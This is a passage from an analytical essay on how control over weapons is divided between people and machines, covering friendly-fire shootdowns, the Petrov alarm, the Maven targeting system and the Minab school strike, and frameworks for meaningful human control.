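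The ship's screens showed the jets as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking ships in the area. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes several faults behind this. The IFF equipment and Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, both failed intermittently. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

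The sailors on duty did not know the IFF equipment was not working. According to The Washington Times (2025), they had just taken over from another shift, but they should still have recognized the jets as friendly from "multiple data points." Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that they also believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

Knowing about the fault mattered so much because it changed what a missing IFF reply meant. Suppose there are ten friendly aircraft in the air for every enemy missile, and missiles never answer an IFF query. If the system misses 1% of friendly replies, about 91% of silent tracks are missiles. If it misses half of them, five friendly aircraft are silent for every missile, and only 17% of silent tracks are missiles. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will think a silent track is very likely a missile when it is probably a friendly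 aircraft. Software that monitored how often known friendly aircraft failed to reply could have warned the crew, and that count is hard for people to keep during an attack.

It is not clear how long the crew had. A cruise missile flying at 300 metres per second would arrive about a minute after appearing over the horizon 10 nautical miles away, so they probably believed they had no more than that. But the jets had been on their way home for some time, and the crew could have known when to expect them.

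Lack of preparation is one reason they did not. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence but took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and many of its crew did not understand when the aircraft would return.

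Investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the crew could not help him regain it. They concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available, and that it could have been prevented at several levels. The captain left the ship about a month later. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour, so his departure does not show that the Navy punished him.

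A human veto helps only if someone uses it promptly. In this case, the officer running the battle watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after one of the aircrews radioed "Stop shooting at us".

The Navy's short summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites poor joint training, weak cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that the crew did not challenge the captain strongly enough. It does not mention the equipment, which clearly played a part. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed, but its own account lists the IFF and radar malfunctions. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and another said the IFF problem affected other ships too.

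The summary does not mention fatigue as a cause of the shootdown either. Investigators did cite fatigue in the Truman's collision with a merchant ship seven weeks later. Fatigue may have contributed to both, but the published findings support that only for the collision.

During months of combat, even organisations with a good record can lose the habits that protect them. Hawley had named carrier flight decks among the few workplaces that handle unexpected events well, but the Truman lost two more jets on this same deployment. One slid out of the hangar, and the other was lost when an arresting wire failed on landing. Investigators linked the second loss to poor maintenance, too few staff and insufficient training.

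### Kuwait, 2026

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, early in the US war with Iran, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six aircrew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and announced an investigation.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites sources who said that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* cites reports that a single jet fired three missiles. If so, a pilot shot down all three F-15Es, and the incident is more like the northern Iraq shootdown than the Patriot ones. The phrase "air defences" had suggested a missile battery, and New Lines Magazine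 took the incident as a warning about AI.

*Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports that in June, three men who said they were Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their raid on an American base in Kuwait had caused the confusion. Iran has an obvious interest in promoting that story. These accounts come from unnamed officials and an enemy broadcaster, so they are much weaker evidence than the recorded data from Vincennes.

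### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

People have also stopped a machine's mistake from spreading. On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov reported it to his superiors as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably triggered the warnings.

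Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the warning. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because a handful would invite retaliation without destroying the Soviet arsenal. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar, which worked independently, had detected nothing, although missiles so early in flight would still have been below its horizon. He had a few minutes to decide, and said afterwards that he was never certain.

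The argument about numbers can be written as a comparison of probabilities. Suppose that before counting the missiles, Petrov thought an attack and a malfunction equally likely, and that 1% of real attacks would begin with five missiles, while 20% of malfunctions would show about that many. Seeing five missiles then makes a malfunction 20 times as likely as an attack (20% divided by 1%). These figures are invented, but the reasoning needs only a rough idea of how an enemy would behave, which the warning system lacked.

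A small strike aimed at Soviet leaders or their communications might also have begun with a few missiles, and the same reasoning would have led Petrov to dismiss it. If warning officers always doubt small attacks, an enemy has a reason to launch one.

Petrov's case supports keeping people in warning systems, but less strongly than its fame suggests. His job was to report, and the decision to launch belonged to others, who might have waited for the radar. Most of the details come from interviews he gave years later, and there was no public inquiry like Fogarty's to check them against. Nobody knows how many other officers would have done the same. Given a report of five missiles from a new satellite system, a current language model could easily flag that a nuclear war would be unlikely to start with so few. It is difficult to test whether a model would have done so without being asked, because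 accounts of Petrov's decision are in the training data.

### Learning from failures

The table covers the incidents whose causes are reasonably well known. The times for Patriot and Gettysburg are rough estimates.

| Incident | What the machine showed | What people believed | Time to decide | Main causes identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | Five nuclear missiles | A false alarm | A few minutes | Sunlight on clouds |
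| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | A descending F-14 | 3 min 40 s | Stress, a misdirected IFF query, unchecked reports |
| Northern Iraq, 1994 | No reliable friendly reply | Iraqi helicopters | Several minutes | Visual misidentification, silent controllers, poor coordination |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | The software was right | About a minute | Misclassification, failed IFF, undertrained crew |
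| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | The software was right, and the launchers would wait | About a minute | Radar interference, a misunderstood automatic mode |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Unknown aircraft | Houthi cruise missiles | About a minute, if they had been missiles | Faulty IFF and data links, little joint training, captain's low awareness |

In most of these cases, information that was not on the operator's screen contradicted the mistaken belief. The crew of the Sides had a better assessment of the airliner, the controllers over Iraq had tracked the Black Hawks, and the carrier group knew when its jets were returning. The information either did not reach the person about to fire or did not change that person's mind. Neither a better algorithm nor a more thoughtful officer would solve this problem alone.

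But six incidents cannot show whether people or machines make more mistakes, because investigators look mainly at engagements that went wrong. Suppose operators overrule an automatic system 100 times in a war and are right 95 times. If only the five mistakes lead to inquiries, the published record will make human intervention look useless. The record would instead make human intervention look better than it is if operators often overruled the system wrongly but, by luck, no harm resulted.

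There can be many uneventful engagements. More than 30 American warships took part in the recent fighting around the Middle East, and Air Force Times reports more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces before the Gettysburg incident. Hawley mentions unconfirmed stories of near misses by Patriot in the 1991 war, which led to no change. To measure an error rate, a military would have to examine a random sample of engagements, including successful ones and those in which the crew held fire. Aegis tapes make this possible because they also record ordinary days.

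Learning from one failure can also encourage the opposite one. In May 1987 the frigate USS Stark failed to defend itself against an Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles killed 37 sailors. The United States then revised its rules to stress that captains in the Gulf need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fogarty listed the memory of the Stark among the influences on Rogers's decision a year later. After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to request approval, so the new rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

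## AI target selection in recent wars

The Pentagon published its inquiry into the Vincennes shootdown in the same year, with data from the ship's tapes. There is much less public evidence about software that proposes targets on land. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US military. It came out of Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video.

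The military wanted Maven Smart System because drones and satellites collect far more than analysts can look at, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of Maxar's images.

### From data feeds to a strike

Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The table combines that account with the one from CSIS.

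| Step | The software's part | The people's part |
|---|---|---|
| Gather data | Combines the feeds on one map | Choose which algorithms to run |
| Find objects | Draws a yellow box around each possible target | Confirm or correct the label |
| Choose a target | Passes the request up the chain of command | Decide whether it is a lawful target and how urgent it is |
| Choose a weapon | Ranks what is available by time, distance and fuel | Pick one |
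| Strike | Transmits the order and shows the result | Give the order, then assess the damage |

People therefore have at least four chances to stop a mistake, and no weapon fires unless someone orders it. On the ten-level scale of automation, the choice of weapon is at about level 3 or 4, while the search for objects is much higher. But the four checks are less independent than they look, because if an analyst accepts a wrong label at the second step, the officers at the later steps see a confirmed target on the same screen.

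Palantir later connected Maven to Claude, Anthropic's large language model, so that staff can ask questions in plain English. A former technology chief of the programme said language models can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time and help develop courses of action.

Much of the time Maven saves used to go to collecting data rather than to judgement. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If that is right, software that did all the collecting would let the same analysts handle about 33 times as many targets while spending as long analysing each one. CSIS says that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, and Cukor's estimate shows how this could be true up to a point. But CSIS gives no error rates to support the claim, and its sources include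 Palantir's own documents.

### Where the figures come from

Three figures appear in many accounts of Maven. The first, that about 20 people can do the work of 2,000, comes from Probasco. In exercises that end with live fire at practice targets, the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Corps used roughly 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000. Probasco doesn't say how the Army measured performance, or whether the small team made as few mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite the same work for a hundredfold cut in the time needed, but Probasco compares numbers of staff.

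The other two come from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. CSIS traces the figure of 179 data feeds to the book. The figure describes the version of Maven used in 2024 by US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, and the number of feeds has since grown. The count measures how much data goes in, and two feeds may repeat the same out-of-date fact.

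According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson said that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS attributes the fivefold figure to an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's image-recognition models. The official said this gain came on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Together, the two gains would make targeting 50 times as fast, more than the factor of 33 that Cukor's estimate could explain. Some of the remaining gain would have to come from more staff, quicker judgements or software that makes part of the judgement itself.

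"Process" is also vague. Five thousand targets a day is the system's capacity, and doesn't measure how many of those targets were genuine, approved by an officer or attacked. Actual use has been much lower. When the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help Ukraine in 2022, it passed on 267 possible targets on its busiest day, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book.

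### Seventeen seconds per target

Five thousand targets a day means a new one about every 17 seconds. If someone spent ten minutes checking each, the checks would take about 833 hours of work every day. The table shows how many reviewers that would require if each worked a 12-hour shift without a break.

| Targets in a day | Hours of checking, at ten minutes each | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
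| 267 (busiest day for Ukraine) | 45 | 4 |
| 1,000 (about the number struck on the first day in Iran) | 167 | 14 |
| 5,000 (Maven's reported capacity) | 833 | 70 |
| 24,000 (the Army's hourly goal, kept up all day) | 4,000 | 334 |

The last row comes from Probasco, who reports that Army leaders hope units will be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. This includes decisions to reject a target as well as to choose one.

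A cell of 20 people could not spend ten minutes on each of 5,000 targets. Even if all 20 worked on nothing else for 12 hours, they would have just under three minutes per target. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was initially sceptical of Maven but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets appeared, with little idea why the software had picked them. This is one person's account, and the targets may all have been good, but it suggests that a step labelled "human validation" can take a second or two.

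The second row is the most informative because it describes a real day of war. Fourteen people could have spent ten minutes on every target, and 84 could have spent an hour, which is a small staff for a military able to strike 1,000 targets in a day. Many of the targets must also have been fixed sites that staff could have checked before the war began. A shortage of time therefore reflects decisions about staffing and schedules at least as much as the speed of the software.

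### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How AI is reshaping modern warfare as US strikes targets* (Singh) cites a Financial Times report that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 in four days. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000. That averages about 430 a day, less than a tenth of Maven's reported capacity.

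It is harder to say how much of this was due to AI. CENTCOM has said publicly that AI tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but it had not named Maven when Manson spoke to Hendrix (2026) for *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Manson had separately established that Maven was used, but pointed out that hitting 1,000 targets in a day "doesn't have to be because of AI". Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons. Some reports go further, such as The Decoder's claim that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which assumes that the model proposed every target struck.

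The speed did not bring a quick victory. By July the head of CENTCOM, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken the pace and scale of strikes for military success. The targeting software was not designed to assess whether more strikes would help win the war.

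### The school at Minab

On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156, including 120 children. Other American accounts say 123 children died, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

The physical evidence points to the United States. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, which Iran does not have. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk hitting the naval base beside the school on the day of the strike. ProPublica reported that President Donald Trump said on 7 March that Iran was responsible, but offered no evidence.

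The building stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, but it had been a school for years. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* describes commercial satellite images from 2017 that show the school walled off from the base, with separate entrances, and images from 2018 that show a football pitch and children's play markings.

The explanation of how it became a target comes from unnamed officials. In September, Bloomberg reported some of their accounts of the Pentagon's internal investigation, and other outlets repeated them. According to these accounts, an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the entry.

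Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* gives the other causes that Bloomberg's sources named. The order for a massive opening attack left less time to finish the target list. Work that took hours in earlier wars took minutes with Maven. The Pentagon had cut the teams that look for risks to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Some CENTCOM staff also relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

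If the last point is accurate, these staff showed the same kind of automation bias as Skitka's students, who overlooked events that their computer aid missed. According to Zee News, Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software failed. Both statements can be true. The staff thought the software was checking for stale intelligence, Palantir says the software was never meant to do that, and the people assigned to look for civilians never saw the site.

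Earlier reports had blamed people. The New York Times wrote in March that officials attributed the strike to a common human error, and Semafor ran the headline *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Semafor noted that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared recent images with earlier ones. These accounts do not really conflict with Bloomberg's, since relying on a tool for a check it does not perform is also a human error. No published report shows that an AI system picked out the school by itself. A former defence official told the Financial Times that the site may have been on target lists for years.

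Published reports do not show what part Claude played in the strike, if any. CSIS explains that Anthropic, Claude's maker, disagreed with the Pentagon in 2026 over terms of service that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop these restrictions, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Neither restriction would have applied to Minab, because people approved the target.

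The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, O'Connor reports. Investigators had given them to CENTCOM in April, and an official told CNN that the release was delayed because failures going back years needed further investigation. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a later Bloomberg report that the document was nearly finished, but that advisers to the defence secretary wanted to hold it until after the elections on 3 November.

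The only published official findings come from a UN-backed fact-finding mission. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding is not binding, and the White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council's work.

In another case, the AI itself seems to have produced the error. CNN reported in September that AI-generated intelligence had led the United States to mistakenly believe that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials discovered the mistake only after forces had moved to compel an inspection. This account is third-hand, taken from Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, an Arabic summary of O'Connor's article. If the account is accurate, a human check caught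 the AI's error, but very late.

### Lavender and the 20-second claim

The best-known claim about rushed approvals concerns Israel. In April 2024 the magazine +972 quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers on Lavender, a program that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

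Kahn and colleagues think the claim about seconds was probably wrong. Citing a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they write that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders would accept. Neither side has published records that would settle this. The officers were anonymous, the army has an obvious interest in having its version believed, and practice may have differed between units or changed during the war.

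Even if reviewers took much longer than 20 seconds, the error rate would depend heavily on the confidence level required. Suppose a program accurately rates how likely each person is to be a militant, and a commander accepts only the 1,000 people with the highest ratings, which average 95%. About 50 of them are not militants. If the commander then lowers the threshold and adds 4,000 people whose ratings average 75%, about 1,000 more people are misidentified. The error rate rises from 5% to 21% with no change to the software. A reviewer with no independent information about these people could not find the mistakes even in 20 minutes.

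The commander in this example makes one decision that affects thousands of people, much as a ship's officers do when they approve the conditions for automatic fire. But the officers set rules for objects that fly at the ship, while the commander decides how many misidentified people it is acceptable to kill.

### The reply that commanders decide

The American military says that people make the decisions. Cooper said that humans keep final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. An international relations scholar and former Navy intelligence officer takes a similar view in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), writing that Maven, Claude and Lavender are decision-support systems, which are only as good as the organisations that use them.

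This accurately describes who gives the order. Critics mostly accept it but doubt that human approval is enough. At Minab, people had the final authority and approved a school as a target. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not ensure control over decisions made with AI. Some writers, including Summers (2026) in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, want to redesign oversight.

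Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that who decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies how staff already work would make the same error faster.

### Using software to find mistakes

Supporters of Maven argue that it can also save civilians. Kraus recounts a raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. In 2021, an American drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the project later wrote that they would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. Nobody can test that claim, and its author had worked on the product.

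Minab is a better example for this argument, because software could plausibly find this kind of error. The evidence was in satellite images, and comparing thousands of old and new images is repetitive work that people do badly. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might rule it out. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies.

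Such a tool could be worthwhile even if most of its flags are wrong. Suppose a military has a list of 10,000 fixed sites, and 50 have become schools, clinics or homes since they were added. A tool that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag about 543 sites, of which 45 have changed. Checking the flagged sites at ten minutes each would take about 90 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for the whole list.

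More than nine in ten of the alarms are false, a higher share than in the Patriot example, but here each false alarm takes up only ten minutes of an analyst's time. Staff can run the check months before a war. The tool still misses five sites, and it could make matters worse if officers take the absence of a flag as proof that a site is military, as some CENTCOM staff reportedly did with Maven.

The tool also needs the right data. Software that searched only the main targeting database would not have found the analyst's note from 2019. Maven's map can outline schools and hospitals in blue as places not to strike, but only if its data identify them. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. Palantir's new tools appeared within months of the strike, which suggests the main obstacle had not been technical.

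### Error rates that nobody has published

The only public accuracy figures for Maven are old and narrow. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Image recognition has improved since then, so Maven is probably more accurate now.

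Those figures measure whether the software can tell a tank from a truck, but a correctly labelled object is not necessarily a lawful target. Maven could recognise every building in Minab and still pass on a database entry that called the school a base. A useful error rate would show what share of the targets officers approved turned out to be civilian, compared with the share in target lists people drew up without AI. Minab shows only that at least one of the somewhat more than 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran was wrong.

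Secrecy makes it hard to learn more. Kraus notes that Maven's budget is classified and that the Pentagon has exempted Maven from freedom-of-information requests for years. Manson conducted hundreds of interviews, but officials who agree to talk may choose what a reporter sees. Many reports about Minab repeat the same Bloomberg article and its unnamed sources, so they can look better corroborated than they are.

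Good reporting can establish that the military used a system, roughly how it works and how particular mistakes happened. Like accident inquiries, it cannot show how often mistakes happen. The military could probably work this out from Maven's records, since the system handles strike requests and can store the damage assessments that follow. Those records could show how often officers rejected a target and how often they approved one that later proved wrong.

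## Rules for deciding who controls what

Militaries have to divide control over weapons between people and machines without knowing how often either makes mistakes in war. Researchers and lawyers have proposed several rules for this. Some require a minimum role for people regardless of error rates, while others give each decision to the person or machine that performs better.

### Sharkey's five levels of human control

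The ten levels of automation describe how much the computer does, while Noel Sharkey's five-level scale starts from what the person does. He presented it at the ICRC's 2014 meeting and judged the levels again in the 2018 guidelines. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapted the scale in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* and were more lenient about levels 3 and 4.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey in 2014 | Sharkey in 2018 | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
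|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before any attack | Acceptable | Ideal | The default |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | The default |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | Could be acceptable, given enough time | Unacceptable | Permissible for known military targets, and in orderly settings where a person confirms there are no civilians |
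| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Permissible for defending occupied sites and vehicles |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with nobody involved | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Sharkey changed his mind about level 3 because of automation bias. The guidelines cite a test of an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles, in which operators became less accurate when the computer's advice was wrong. This looks like the experiment with 64 students described earlier, which supports a narrower conclusion. The students chose from a ranking of three missiles, which is closer to level 2, and they didn't judge whether a target was lawful. The experiment seems to count against ranked lists at least as much as against single recommendations, and Sharkey does warn that people may simply accept the top item on a ranked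 list.

The line between levels 2 and 3 can also blur. A program that offers one plausible target and two absurd ones is formally level 2, but the person has no more real choice than at level 3. What the person knows matters more than the number of options. Roff and Moyes (2021), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, start from the premise that someone who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in any substantive sense. The artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" would fail that test at any level, but an officer with an hour and fresh satellite images could pass it even at level 3.

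Sharkey's own conditions for meaningful control support the same conclusion. The person should know the target area at the time of the attack, be able to notice changes, take an active part, have time to deliberate, and have a quick way to stop the attack. None of these conditions depends on how many targets the program suggests. The evidence on automation bias therefore fits the later ban less well than it fits Sharkey's 2014 position that level 3 could be acceptable if the person has enough time to deliberate.

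The conditions, if applied strictly, would forbid automatic missile defence. In 2014 Sharkey made a cautious exception for such systems, but the 2018 guidelines contain none. Amoroso and Tamburrini address this by replacing the single formula with "if-then" rules, in which the mission, the place and the way the weapon works determine the level of control. They would allow level 4 for Phalanx, a gun that defends American ships, and for Israel's Iron Dome. They would require more control over weapons that loiter, swarm or rely on machine learning.

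These exceptions need more detail. Target recognition now relies so heavily on machine learning that the last condition would cover most new weapons. The exception for defending occupied sites also seems to cover Patriot's use in 2003, but it does not mention the friendly air traffic that made the system's automatic mode dangerous.

### Dividing control by stage

Sharkey's levels concern the last steps before an attack. Another rule sets the level of automation separately for each stage of a decision, high for gathering and analysing information and low for deciding. The Tomahawk prototype worked this way after its designers removed the ranking, and Maven works roughly this way too. The rule has some experimental support, since people and AI seem to do better when they split a task than when both do all of it.

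When software does the analysis and a person makes the decision, the analysis can leave that person little to decide. This happened to a Patriot crew when the system's software labelled a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. A military that follows this rule has to give the person who decides some information that did not come through the same software.

The deciding stage also involves more than one question. According to Summers, British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether a strike could comply with the law, while a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out at all. A lawful strike may anger a country whose support is needed for a peace settlement, or make local people unwilling to help the army. Software could do much of the work needed to answer the legal question, such as finding nearby hospitals and estimating blast damage. No fixed rule can settle the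 policy question. Summers wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements humans should keep making.

### Dividing control by uncertainty

Cummings's framework gives uncertain decisions to people. Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, applies it to fixed and moving targets in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). Planners choose a fixed target days or weeks ahead, with advice from analysts and lawyers. A Tomahawk can then fly more than 1,000 miles and hit a mapped building to within metres, more accurately than a tired pilot under fire. Cummings concludes that people exercise the most meaningful control when they approve such a target, and that little is lost if nobody controls the missile afterwards.

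Cummings would leave moving targets to people because machine vision was unreliable. One program in 2019 misidentified familiar vehicles in unusual positions, such as a school bus lying on its side. Vision programs have since improved a great deal, and people also do badly with moving targets. A government inquiry found 130 human errors behind the 1994 shootdown of two American helicopters over Iraq.

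Cummings's example of a fixed target exposes a gap in the rule. In 1999 an American satellite-guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and a poor review process missed the error. Cummings says this should have been a low-uncertainty attack because the target was known and did not move, but the planners were wrong about what stood at the coordinates. The missile strike on the school at Minab was also accurate but based on a false belief about the building.

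The rule must therefore separate uncertainty about where a target is from uncertainty about what it is. A computer can guide a weapon to a building's coordinates even when people still need to check what the building is. The rule doesn't help people notice that they are uncertain, though. The planners in 1999 thought they knew what they were bombing, and the crew of USS Gettysburg did not know that their identification equipment was failing.

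### Letting the better performer decide

Heller would keep people in the loop only where a weapon cannot be trusted. Cummings similarly argues that militaries would be obliged to use autonomous targeting if it ever proved better than human targeting. This rule can change with the technology, so it does not depend on a list of abilities that may be out of date.

Whether a machine is better than a person depends on the measure. A machine that makes fewer mistakes on average may make many more in smoke or in a crowded city. The comparison should also include a person advised by the machine, since the pair may do better than either alone or worse than the machine. A roboticist at the ICRC meeting expected the public to demand that machines outperform people, because people forgive machines' mistakes less readily than their own.

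Who bears the burden of proof matters most in practice, because the military has not published Maven's error rates. If a military must show that its machine is better before delegating, the public evidence does not yet justify letting Maven approve targets. Requiring critics to show that the machine is worse would favour delegation, because secrecy makes that harder to show.

### Comparing expected losses

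A simple calculation makes this rule more precise by including time. Let *e*ₘ be the chance that the machine makes a serious mistake, and *e*ₕ(*t*) the chance that a person does so when given time *t*. Let *L* be the cost of the mistake and *D*(*t*) the cost of waiting. The machine should decide alone if

*e*ₘ*L* < *e*ₕ(*t*)*L* + *D*(*t*).

More time usually makes a person more accurate but increases the harm from delay. A designer should therefore compare the machine with a person who has the amount of time that best balances the two.

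Part of this reasoning appears in a September 2026 memo on defences against drones by the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The memo concerns approval to field the equipment and does not change the rules for operating it.

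In the earlier raid of six missiles, each defensive shot works 80% of the time. Suppose the ship has time for three shots at each missile if the computer fires at once, but only two if an officer first takes 15 seconds to check. The check raises the chance that at least one missile gets through from about 5% to 22%. If that would kill 50 sailors, the delay would cause about 8.5 more deaths on average.

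But some alarms are false. Suppose that each false alarm is an airliner carrying 200 people, and that the officer catches half of the false alarms. The table leaves out deaths that would occur even if the weapon fired immediately.

| Share of alarms that are airliners | Expected deaths, computer alone | Expected deaths, officer checks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 9.4 | Computer alone |
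| 8% | 16 | 15.8 | About equal |
| 50% | 100 | 54 | Officer checks |

Only the traffic and the likelihood of an attack differ between rows; the computer and the officer are the same. A ship might therefore reasonably use automatic fire in the open ocean during a mass attack and switch it off near a busy coast. If the officer also wrongly vetoes 5% of the responses to real raids, the officer's check becomes worthwhile when about 9.5% of alarms are false, instead of 8%. The table counts sailors and passengers equally, so a government that gave more weight to civilians would want the officer to check at a lower share of false alarms.

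Suppose that one in 200 fixed targets on a list has become a civilian site, as in the earlier example of an old target list, and that bombing such a site kills 100 people. A computer that works from the list alone would cause an average of 0.5 wrongful deaths per target. An analyst who spends an hour checking recent images and catches 80% of the errors would reduce this to 0.1. The building will still be there in an hour, and skipping the check would be justified only if the delay caused more than 0.4 deaths per target.

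Across 1,000 targets, the hour-long checks would save 400 lives. But an analyst who has ten seconds and sees only the old record will catch almost nothing, so the review adds very little safety.

To use the rule, a military would have to replace these invented error rates with real ones. The rule also leaves out the argument from dignity.

### What a reviewer adds

Most militaries that use targeting software keep a person to approve its proposals. How much that helps depends on how many bad proposals the person catches. If software makes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers mistakenly reject 10% of the good ones, they reject 90 good proposals.

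| | No review | Reviewers catch 80% of bad proposals | Reviewers catch 20% of bad proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals approved | 1,000 | 830 | 890 |
| Wrong targets among them | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Share that is wrong | 10% | 2.4% | 9.0% |
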